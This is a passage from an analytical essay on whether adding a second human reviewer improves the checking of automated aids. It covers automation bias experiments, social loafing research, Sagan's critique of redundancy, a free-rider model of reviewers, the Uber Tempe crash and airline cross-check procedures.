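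The experiment with pilots had no control group of pilots flying alone. It can show that having two professionals in a cockpit does not eliminate the errors, but not whether two pilots make as many errors as one. If pilots flying alone had made four errors and crews had made two, the crews would still have shown automation bias.

A difference between these crews and the pilots who flew alone in earlier studies could come from the events, the simulator or the choice of pilots. Skitka's two student experiments show how unreliable such comparisons are. Comparing them gives conflicting results, and neither can be trusted because the second experiment had half as many flights and different training conditions. Solo students in the first experiment averaged 3.92 commission errors, almost the same as the 3.84 for the mixture of pairs and individuals with normal training in the second, which suggests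 that a partner made no difference. For omission errors, however, the same groups averaged 2.44 and 1.85, which would fit a considerable benefit from a partner.

A better test would assign pilots at random to fly alone or in crews through the same events. This is difficult because the work in a modern airliner is designed for two pilots, and one pilot doing all of it might make more errors from overload. The student experiment avoided this problem by giving the pilot in each pair the same tasks as a person working alone, and giving the co-pilot extra work.

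### How later writers describe the result

The report to NASA says that crew size had no significant effect. The abstract of the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), makes the stronger claim that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make omission and commission errors. The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that. To show equality, researchers would have to specify the largest difference that is too small to matter, then rule out anything larger. Ruling out a benefit of half an error per crew with reasonable confidence would take several times as many crews as this experiment had.

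*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* makes the more careful claim that automation bias can affect decisions "in individuals as well as in teams". Both the student and the pilot experiments support this claim, which doesn't require teams and individuals to be affected equally. The review also says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the student experiment if "prevent" means eliminate, but if it means reduce, the drop in commission errors after automation bias training counts against it.

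*Check the box!*, a paper about AI systems that help select job applicants, goes further than the evidence allows. It describes the student experiment as comparing "joint decision-making" in crews with individual decisions, and concludes that crews and individuals were equally prone to automation bias and that deciding as a team was not a suitable way to reduce it.

But the students did not really decide jointly. One steered and pressed the buttons while the other did arithmetic and could offer a warning. Two recruiters who each read an application and must both agree before accepting the program's recommendation have more time and equal authority, and neither has to interrupt the other. They could still fail together, for instance if both read the program's score before the application, but Skitka's experiment gives little indication of how often that would happen.

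## Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility among checkers

Skitka's error counts cannot show whether students looked at the instruments less because they had a partner. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have since measured this directly, using a task in which people must click on a reading to see it.

If people do check less when others are present, social loafing is one possible reason. The presence of others can affect people's work in several other ways, some of which improve it. The table gives an example of each for two operators who monitor the same aid.

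| Effect | What happens | Example in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | A person makes less effort because the work is pooled | An operator opens fewer readings when only the crew's joint score counts |
| Diffusion of responsibility | A person feels less obliged to act because others could | An operator sees an odd reading and assumes the other will report it |
| Free riding | A person deliberately leaves the work to others and shares the benefit | An operator decides to skip checks because the other one does them |
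| Coordination loss | The group falls short although everyone tries | Both operators check the same reading and neither checks the next |
| Social facilitation | A person does a simple, well-practised task better in company | An operator checks faster with someone else in the room |
| Social compensation | A person works harder to make up for a weak partner | An operator checks more after seeing the other miss something |

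Writers do not always separate these effects. For example, *Making better decisions in groups* uses "social loafing" and "free-riding" as two names for one problem. But someone can loaf without deciding to, and may honestly report having tried hard. The remedies also differ, since scoring each operator separately might stop them loafing but would not stop them from checking the same reading twice.

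### Classic evidence

*Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a 1913 experiment in which Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull on a rope. Groups pulled with less force than the sum of their members' individual pulls, and the shortfall grew with group size. The men may have made less effort, or they may have pulled at slightly different moments (a coordination loss).

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated reduced effort from poor coordination by asking students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Some students shouted alone but believed that others were shouting with them. They produced 82 percent of their solo volume when they believed they had one companion and 74 percent when they believed they had five. Poor coordination cannot explain this drop, because nobody else was shouting.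 In real groups of six, the volume per person fell to 36 percent, so coordination losses were large too.

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the victim's voice cut out. This fell to 62 percent among those who believed one other person was listening and 31 percent among those who believed four were. If real bystanders behaved this way and decided independently, the chance that at least one would help would be about 86 percent with two bystanders and 84 percent with five. The victim would be about as likely to get help as with a single bystander, even though each person would be much less likely to act.

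Harkins and Szymanski (1989) studied a task closer to monitoring. According to Skitka, people watching a computer screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in three-person groups as they did alone.

Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies of social loafing and found a moderate average loss of effort. They argue that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to help produce a result they value. Loafing is therefore greater when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well, and when members' contributions duplicate each other. When two operators watch the same reliable aid, all of these conditions may hold except that the task seems unimportant.

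Loafing isn't inevitable, though. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue that psychologists came to see it as nearly unavoidable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments, and they review field and vignette studies in which people often worked harder in groups than alone. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, also found gains in effort when they reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances from individual and relay races. But relay swimmers are timed individually, and each swims a leg that nobody else will. Someone monitoring an aid alongside a colleague usually has no individual score or separate share of the work, so I expect the laboratory results to apply better to checkers.

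### The Berlin experiments on simultaneous monitoring

In the first of the Berlin experiments, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) compared people who believed they were monitoring an automated process alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. Those with a supposed crewmate checked the automation less and had a higher risk of omission errors. But as Cymek and colleagues point out, the researchers did not compare the combined performance of two people with that of one. People working alone also performed so close to the maximum that a pair could hardly have done better (a ceiling effect).

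Cymek and colleagues made that comparison in 2016. On each of 144 trials, an aid displayed a diagnosis of a chemical reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action it proposed to take. Participants had to click on two readings to check the diagnosis fully. The chamber disappeared after five seconds unless the participant started checking, and each reading they opened added three seconds. Participants also had to solve subtraction problems to order chemicals, and open and close valves to replace coolant.

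People who shared the monitoring sat next to their partner behind a partition and were not allowed to talk. The researchers told them that only the team's performance would count. When one partner checked a trial, the check counted for both, but the other partner was not told about it.

| Who checked | Full checks, of 144 | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
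| One person sharing the task | 84.6 | 59% |
| The pair, counting trials that either checked | 125.0 | 87% |

People who shared the task made 25 percent fewer full checks than people working alone. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because each group had 18 people. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 53 fewer checks.

The gap also grew during the 48-minute session, because people working alone checked slightly more as time went on and people sharing the task checked slightly less. Pairs were clearly ahead in the first eight minutes, but their lead then almost disappeared. This might be a concern for real control rooms, where shifts last for hours, though nobody knows whether the trend would have continued.

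The aid never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results concern checking, not error detection. Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments with automation failures, in which people monitored an aid alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Those who shared the task and expected to be evaluated only as a team checked less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, these partners did no better than one person.

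### Whether loafing explains the missing advantage

A 25 percent loss per person is usually too small to cancel the benefit of a second checker. By the break-even formula, it cancels the benefit for independent checkers only if a person working alone catches at least 89 percent of failures. At lower rates, either something else must also be reducing the benefit or the experiment failed to detect it. The table shows how much correlation between the partners' misses would be enough to cancel the remaining benefit.

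| Catch rate of one person alone | Each person's rate after a 25% loss | Pair's rate if misses are independent | Correlation that removes the pair's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 70% | 52.5% | 77% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 60% | 84% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 67.5% | 89% | None needed |

In the 2016 experiment, people working alone checked 78 percent of trials. If two people checked independently, each could check up to 32 percent fewer trials than that before the pair together checked fewer trials than one person working alone. People in the real pairs each checked 25 percent fewer, or 59 percent of trials. At that rate, two people checking independently should together check 83 percent, or about 119 trials. The real pairs checked 125, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same trials. A ceiling effect does not explain the result either, since people working alone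 left 32 trials unchecked.

The main problem was that the experiment was too small. The pairs' lead of 12.7 checks was not significant (p = 0.18), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 fewer checks than one person to 31 more, close to the 32 more that checking every trial would have meant. If the true lead was 7 checks, as independence predicts after allowing for loafing, the experiment had only about a 12 percent chance of detecting it. The reported test also seems to treat the data as 36 separate scores, although 18 people form only nine pairs. If the researchers entered each pair's score twice, the uncertainty is even greater.

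Cymek and colleagues conclude in their abstract that loafing can "fully compensate" for the gain from a second person. Their data are compatible with that, but also with the second person nearly eliminating unchecked trials. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that people check less when they work with someone else, but very little evidence that pairs check no more than individuals.

The 2018 result is harder to explain away because it concerns failures that people found. If people working alone again found about 80 percent of failures, pairs would have been only about four points ahead even with independent misses, which is a small difference to detect. A correlation of 0.17 between their misses would have removed that lead, and that much correlation is plausible if some failures are harder to spot than others. If people working alone found 90 percent or more, loafing would be enough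 to explain the result.

### Individual feedback as a remedy

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* also tested a remedy, in which a second group shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Each person in this group checked about as much and found about as many failures as someone working alone, and pairs now had an advantage over people working alone.

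This is the strongest evidence that motivation caused the original loss. People in both groups had a partner, so distraction by a partner cannot explain why only one group checked less. The feedback was due only at the end, so people cannot have improved by learning from it. Expecting someone to look at their individual results was apparently enough to prevent the loss.

Individual feedback is harder to provide in a workplace, because the aid's errors are rare and nobody may know about the ones that both people missed. A control room could plant false diagnoses and record which operator noticed each one. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or operators might learn to catch only the planted ones. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a similar practice already used at airports, where scanners insert images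 of fake threats into X-rays of bags so that screeners encounter threats more often.

Feedback might help people who don't realize that they are checking less, but those who loaf deliberately because they think their checks are unnecessary need a reason to think otherwise. In the 2016 experiment, people sharing the task gave a median rating of 1.5 on a four-point scale for feeling solely responsible for it, compared with 4 for people working alone. But they did not report significantly less motivation.

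Cymek later asked people who inspected images after a partner whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone. Those who could see the partner's marks averaged 5.18 out of 7, compared with 6.12 for the partners who went first. Cymek takes this as a sign that people consciously adjust their effort. But the difference just missed significance even on a one-sided test (p = 0.051), and people may not want to admit to an experimenter that they slacked off.

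### Loafing on the machine

A person working alone with an aid also has a kind of partner. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people loaf when working with a robot. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects such as scratches and faulty soldering. The images were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long.

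About half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but missed five defects in the last quarter. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of these, compared with 4.23 for students working alone. Yet the two groups spent about the same time searching, uncovered about the same area, and gave similar ratings of their effort and responsibility.

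*Lean back or lean in?* suggests that students working with the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention. If so, counting clicks or measuring time can underestimate loafing, and people's effort in the 2016 experiment may have fallen by more than the 25 percent measured in clicks.

I am less sure that this was loafing. Students working alone had 24 unmarked defects to find in every quarter of the session, whereas students with the robot had none in the first three. People tend to miss rare targets even when they search alone, an effect Cymek describes for mammograms and baggage, so the students with the robot may have stopped expecting unmarked defects. A fairer comparison would include a group who worked without a robot on boards that rarely had defects. The difference between the groups is also statistically weak, because the reported p value of 0.029 fits only a one-sided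 test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

In an earlier experiment, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, and Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) found no loss of performance with either a human or a robot partner. People tended to report the least effort when working with the robot. Neither experiment is strong evidence that people treat a robot as they would a human colleague.

Students in Skitka's study made more errors if they felt that the aid had let them hand over responsibility, but that feeling may not have caused the errors. Believing that the aid made their responses more accurate had almost the same correlations with omission errors (0.44) and commission errors (0.59). Students may have checked less because they trusted the aid, and afterwards described this as handing over responsibility. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how responsible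 people feel while keeping the aid's apparent accuracy the same.

In an experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), however, people paired with an AI rated themselves more responsible for a moral failure by their team than people paired with a human did, with average ratings of 47.8 and 40.8. But someone could easily take the blame afterwards without having stayed alert beforehand.

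### When checking less makes sense

Checking takes time, and a person with a good partner may be right to do less of it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that definitions of complacency generally require monitoring to fall below some suitable rate, so a drop in checking is not in itself a fault. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 100 decisions and catching an error is worth the effort of 200 checks. For someone working alone, each check is then worth twice the effort it takes. If a partner already checks 60 percent of decisions, a further check on a random decision falls on one the partner hasn't checked only 40 percent of the time, so it is worth only 0.8 times the effort.

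Such an arrangement can work well. In the robot experiment, the robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and students found an average of 3.3 of the other five, so the team would have found about 98 percent if nobody removed a correct mark. Students working alone found about 80 percent. Because of the apparent loss of attention, the team would have missed about one more defect in 96.

This defence is more convincing if people use the effort they save for something else. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid kept their symbol on the moving target no better than students without it. Cymek and colleagues measured performance on the subtraction and coolant tasks but did not report it, so readers cannot tell whether people who checked less did better on them. In a later Berlin experiment, where one person checked after another, second checkers who could see a reliable partner's results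 checked less but put no more effort into their other task, for which they alone were responsible.

Dividing the work also requires knowing what the other person has done. In the 2016 experiment, two partners made about 169 full checks between them, enough to cover all 144 trials, but they checked about 44 trials twice and left 19 unchecked. If one partner had taken the odd-numbered trials and the other the even-numbered ones, each would have made 72 checks, about 13 fewer than they did, and no trial would have gone unchecked.

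With such a split, only one person checks each trial, which matters when people can look at an error without noticing it. Students working alone found about 85 percent of the five critical circuit board defects. Two people with that detection rate would still find about 85 percent if they divided the boards between them. If both searched every board attentively and independently, they would find about 98 percent, but it would take twice the work.

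## When extra reviewers make an organization less reliable

People who share a monitoring task often check less, but in the Berlin experiments pairs never did clearly worse than one person. Some organizational theorists go further and argue that adding people to a safety task can make an organization less safe. Their examples are mostly guards, engines and spacecraft, and only part of their reasoning applies to people who review an automated aid.

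### Why organizations duplicate work

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He begins with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that overlapping units, which administrators tend to see as waste, can likewise make a reliable organization out of unreliable parts.

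He also thought organizations need overlap to notice their mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he writes that error "could not be detected" with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". If one person accepts an aid's recommendation, nobody has a second verdict to compare it with. If two people review it separately and disagree, one of them is wrong, and someone can find out which. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) makes the same argument about rockets. The US Department of Defense paid an average of over $400 million per launch, and the post argues that nobody would have known a launch could cost under $100 million if SpaceX had not built a rival rocket.

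Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) calculates how redundancy reduces the risk of failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his example of a car with two brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in 100, and three circuits would all fail together one time in 1,000. Bendor states that this arithmetic works if a fault in one circuit does not impair the others.

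### How extra protection can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards might reduce security. He gives three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

One problem is that an extra part can destroy the parts it is supposed to back up. Sagan imagines an airliner on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, disable all the other engines. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and the aircraft can fly on any single engine. It would crash on 100 flights in 100,000 with one engine, 80 with two, and 120 with three.

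Sagan's third engine does damage because it adds a new way to crash. An extra guard can do damage by secretly helping the attackers, and a reviewer of an aid could do it by altering a correct record or talking a colleague out of a valid objection. Someone who can only add objections can't cause more missed errors in these ways, although false objections cause other problems. Common causes, which make two reviewers miss the same error, are different. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, points out that no amount of redundancy can bring the failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures. That limits how much an extra reviewer can help, but a reviewer who is fooled by the same advice as everyone else does no damage.

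Sagan's next reason is shirking. He points out that people, unlike redundant machine parts, know when they have backup. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this is partly why more than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft without noticing that some switches were apparently upside down. But he has no evidence that fewer reviewers would have looked harder. The reviewers may all have relied on the same faulty drawings.

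The remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals, or O-rings, in a booster rocket. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring would hold if the first one leaked, although the cold had affected both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the launch decision to NASA's rules and engineering culture, which had come to treat known risks as acceptable, so the accident is not clear proof of overcompensation.

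Overcompensation could cancel the benefit of a second reviewer even if both reviewers work hard. In the invented control room, one operator missed 40 of the aid's 100 errors and a pair missed 25. If managers felt safe enough to give the aid harder work, and it then made more than 160 errors a year, a pair missing errors at the same rate would miss more than 40.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents suggests that complexity is another danger. Complex systems contain "unfamiliar or unintended feedback loops", a phrase quoted in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010), and each safety device adds more connections that can go wrong. At the Fermi nuclear reactor, a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Extra reviewers add handovers, conflicting verdicts and doubts about who has the final say. They can also hide failures, as Sagan noted in *The Limits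 of Safety* (1993). If a second reviewer quietly corrects the first one's mistakes, nobody may notice that the first has stopped checking.

### A model of reviewers who rely on each other

Landau and Bendor took each unit's reliability as given. Later theorists let the units choose how hard to work. Ting (2003) does this for government agencies in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, and Cheng (2005) gives a very simple model of this kind in *Redundancy and Reliability*.

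In the model, n reviewers independently look for an error that is present with probability e. Each reviewer misses it with probability q, and if they all miss it, each of them suffers a penalty B. Checking takes effort, and its cost c(q) rises ever more steeply as q falls. Reviewer i chooses a miss rate to minimize

e·B·q₁q₂…qₙ + c(qᵢ).

A reviewer's extra check makes a difference only if everyone else misses the error, because otherwise a colleague would have caught it anyway. If all reviewers behave alike, the others all miss it with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Each reviewer keeps checking until a little more effort costs as much as it saves:

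e·B·qⁿ⁻¹ = −c′(q).

In equilibrium, no reviewer gains by checking more or less. When another reviewer joins, each person's checks matter less often, so everyone checks less.

The chance that the whole group misses the error is qⁿ. An extra reviewer adds one more factor to this product but also makes every factor larger. Cheng shows that the group becomes more reliable only if

−q·c″(q)/c′(q) > 1.

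Whenever a reviewer cuts their miss rate by 1 percent, the effort needed to cut it further must rise by more than 1 percent. If it does, reviewers save a lot of effort by relaxing slightly and have little reason to relax further.

For a numerical example, let p = 1 − q be a reviewer's catch rate, let the effort of checking be p²/2, and let the expected penalty e·B be 0.8 in the same units. A reviewer working alone minimizes 0.8(1 − p) + p²/2 by choosing p = 0.8. With an equally careful partner, the benefit of checking is multiplied by the partner's miss rate, so p = 0.8(1 − p), or about 0.44. Together they catch 1 − 0.56², or 69 percent of errors, compared with 80 percent for one reviewer alone. Three reviewers would catch 72 percent, and it would take eight to do better than one.

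With this cost function, a pair does worse than one person if that person would catch more than about 62 percent of errors alone. If one person would catch 30 percent alone, which is closer to what people achieve when checking persuasive AI advice, each member of a pair would catch 23 percent and the pair together would catch 41 percent.

It depends even more on the cost function. In each row of the table, one reviewer alone catches 80 percent.

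| How the cost of checking rises | Each of two reviewers catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the catch rate | 44% | 69% |
| Each halving of the miss rate costs the same | 55% | 80% |
| Each halving of the miss rate costs twice as much as the last | 66% | 88% |

In the middle row, two reviewers split the checking that one would have done alone. The first row departs from Cheng's assumption that perfect checking is infinitely costly, but adding a cost that rises steeply only very close to perfection would barely change the figures.

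Nobody has measured which row describes real reviewers. The first row requires each person's catch rate to fall by 44 percent when they work with others. In the 2016 Berlin experiment, people made 25 percent fewer checks, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall of 44 percent.

The shared penalty is just as important to the result. Reviewers in the model suffer only when everyone misses an error, and they correctly predict how carefully their colleagues check. If each reviewer instead bore the penalty for every error they missed, even if a colleague caught it, the number of colleagues would not affect how hard anyone worked. Each reviewer would catch 80 percent of errors, and a pair would catch 96 percent.

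### Less than expected, nothing, or harm

The claim that an extra reviewer adds less than expected has the best support, which comes from both the Berlin experiments and Skitka's. Their results are also compatible with an extra reviewer adding nothing, but the experiments were too small to test that.

The evidence for harm is much weaker. None of the experiments found crews or monitoring pairs significantly worse than individuals. The evidence consists of disputed explanations of single accidents and models that depend on guesses about how much people shirk. To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that one guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply to Sagan, lowers it by a fixed proportion instead. The table shows the chance that at least one guard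 succeeds.

| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts it by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the proportional version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't expect effectiveness to collapse at six guards. But even on Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, and the group does worse than one guard only when it reaches five. The illustration therefore gives no reason to think a second reviewer does harm, though it gives some reason to doubt the value of a fourth or fifth.

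Bunn found no public data on how strong any of these effects are. He suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities use to test their defences, although guards know when they are being tested and probably shirk less then. He also described a cause of harm unrelated to shirking. A facility that expands its guard force in a hurry may rely on overtime, vet recruits less carefully or shorten their training. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that this happened at some US nuclear plants after 2001. This is field evidence that the average guard may have become less effective, but not that the plants became less secure. A hospital that quickly doubled its number of reviewers could face the same problem.

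In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Managers in the simulation hire guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. Infiltrators then become more common, security falls, and the managers hire still more guards until the money runs out. Shirking wasted resources and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation left the facility more vulnerable to infiltrators but did not make security backfire. The vicious circle might disappear if supervision grew with the guard force, so the simulation supports hiring more supervisors more strongly than it supports hiring fewer guards.

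### Uber's change from two operators to one

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, seems to be a counterexample, because it happened after Uber had removed the second person from its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

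Until the autumn of 2017, two Uber employees rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, watching the road and ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It said a new tablet had made the note-taking simpler and the change let it run more test cars.

About five months later, the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

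The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and had taken away a layer of protection. It said a second person could have spotted the hazard and would also have reminded the driver of her responsibilities. The reminder seems more valuable. A passenger would have had the whole trip to notice the television show, but perhaps two seconds after seeing the pedestrian to shout and get a response from a driver who was looking at her phone. Uber normally dismissed or retrained operators it caught using their phones, and it encouraged staff to report each other, so a colleague in the next seat could have made the operator more accountable. This is the opposite of the effect Sagan describes.

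However, we cannot tell from the crash how much safer two operators were than one. The NTSB does not compare crash rates per mile with one operator and with two. Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, but it used both arrangements during that period, and the NTSB does not say how many of the 18 had a colleague in the car. Supervisors also rarely watched the videos, so most violations may have gone unnoticed.

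Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions. Uber's software held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, partly to let the operator take over. The engineers were relying on an operator who was relying on the software, which fits Sagan's warning about backups quite well.

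When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. But it also reactivated the emergency braking, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and limited its test cars to 25 miles per hour. A better safety record after these changes would not have shown which one was responsible. The NTSB's only recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a safety management system, and the agency did not ask for a rule requiring two operators.

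### How a second person can remain useful

Defenders of redundancy can accept that people shirk and still reject Sagan's conclusion. Ghaffarzadegan summarizes two other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. If a site needs four guards to repel an attack, the fourth is not a spare, so the others have no reason to think their own work is unnecessary.

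The same applies to reviewers with separate duties. If one checks that a loan application contains the right person's records and another checks the aid's risk score, neither can assume that the other has done their part. Bunn adds that some protections require more people, such as the rule that nobody may handle a nuclear weapon alone. The second person watches the first, which makes shirking harder.

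Bakx points out that replacing one person with another achieves little if both approach the situation with the same assumptions. She studied the two-person crews of Apache attack helicopters. The pilot in front usually commands and operates the sensors and weapons, while the one behind flies. Her observations and interviews suggest that the pilots rely extensively on each other's checks. But their similar training and membership in the same unit can make it hard for either to offer a fresh view, and she warns against trusting such checks blindly. She did not measure how many errors the crews caught.

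The free-rider model shows why individual accountability should preserve the benefit, as the promise of individual feedback did in one of the Berlin experiments.

These remedies can conflict. If duties are completely separate, only one person looks for each kind of error, so the duties have to overlap where a miss would be most serious. Uber's original passenger-seat operator mainly took notes. After the crash, Uber kept that task but also made the second operator explicitly responsible for watching the road and the software.

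## Cross-checking and callouts in airline cockpits

After the Tempe crash, Uber told its second operator exactly what to watch. Airlines also prescribe what each pilot must say and when. Skitka's student crews had no prescribed callouts, so airline cockpits provide better evidence of what happens when a procedure requires two people to check each other.

### Crew resource management

Airlines teach teamwork under the name crew resource management (CRM), which means using all available information, equipment and people to fly safely. According to *Safety behaviours* (2019), a booklet from the Australian aviation regulator CASA, the US Air Force called for teamwork training in 1951 after reviewing 7,518 accidents. Airlines began to offer it in the mid-1980s, and commercial aircrew must now take it.

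By the 1970s, aircraft had become so reliable that crews accounted for most new accidents. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues mention two such accidents that showed the need for training. United flight 173 ran out of fuel, and Eastern flight 401 crashed while a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted its crew.

Early courses borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles, which many pilots disliked. Crews now do most of this training in simulators, alongside practice in flying skills. They learn to share information, shift work away from an overloaded colleague and speak up when something looks wrong. The training also assumes that every pilot makes mistakes and that the crew's job is to catch them in time.

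On each flight, one pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft or the automation that steers it. The other, the pilot monitoring, watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, reads checklists aloud and talks to air traffic control. The captain can take either role but always has final responsibility. Airlines used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying". Many changed the name after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expanded its guidance on monitoring in 2003, according to *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010).

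### Checking one automation entry

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend to 24,000 feet while the autopilot is on. Details vary between airlines, but a full cross-check runs roughly as follows.

1. The pilot flying sets 24,000 on the autopilot's control panel and says the number aloud.
2. The pilot monitoring, who also heard the clearance, reads the new altitude on the main flight display and repeats it.
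3. Both pilots read the top of the display, which shows what mode the automation is in, to confirm that the aircraft will descend and level off.
4. At 25,000 feet, the pilot monitoring calls "one thousand to go", and both watch the aircraft level off.
5. If it doesn't level off, the pilot monitoring says so and the pilot flying corrects it.

Shively and colleagues describe this pattern as "verbalize, verify, monitor". The check is shared, because the second pilot hears the first pilot's number before reading the display. It is useful because the second pilot has their own memory of the clearance, but hearing a colleague confidently say something else may weaken that memory.

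The timing of the callout matters too. An alerting system chimes shortly before the aircraft levels off. Dismukes and Berman count a callout made only after the chime as a deviation, because the chime has already prompted the pilot and the callout is no longer an independent warning.

Callouts are most strictly scripted just before landing. By a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, the aircraft must have the right speed, thrust and configuration. If it does not, the approach is unstabilized, and the pilots must abandon the landing and go around. The pilot monitoring only has to point out that the approach fails these criteria, without persuading anyone that it is dangerous.

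| What goes wrong | Whether a cross-check catches it |
|---|---|
| The pilot flying sets the wrong altitude | Yes, if the other pilot remembers the clearance and reads the display |
| One pilot mishears the clearance | Usually, because the two pilots expect different numbers |
| Both mishear it in the same way | No, though the controller may notice when a pilot reads it back |
| The altitude is right but the automation is in the wrong mode | Only if the pilots also read the mode and understand it |
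| The automation changes mode later | Only if someone is still looking |
| One faulty sensor feeds both pilots' displays | No, unless they consult another instrument |
| A faulty sensor feeds the automation and only one of the displays | Only if the pilots compare displays and know which sensor the automation uses |

When one sensor feeds both displays, it is a common cause. The pilots can follow the procedure perfectly and agree on a false reading.

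### What crews do in practice

Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from procedure he could see, however minor. He and Key Dismukes counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Crews have many opportunities to deviate, and one airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses. They therefore estimated that crews deviated on probably well under one percent of those opportunities.

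Crews corrected only 18 percent of the 899 deviations. The pilot who had deviated made 17 percent of these corrections, the other pilot made 63 percent (about 100), and other people, such as air traffic controllers, made 19 percent. Some pilots might have noticed their own mistakes a little later if the other pilot had not corrected them first.

| Type of deviation | Number observed | Number corrected |
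|---|---|---|
| Error on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Aircraft system wrongly configured | 62 | 32 |
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 |

Crews corrected most of the wrong entries on the control panel, though with only 18 cases the true rate could be from about 50 to over 90 percent. They almost never corrected a missed check. Wrong entries show on a display or change what the aircraft does, but a missed check usually has no visible effect because there was no error to find. In one case, a first officer set and called out a new altitude, but the captain was distracted by conversation and did not verify it. The entry was probably right, but the crew was relying on the first officer alone.

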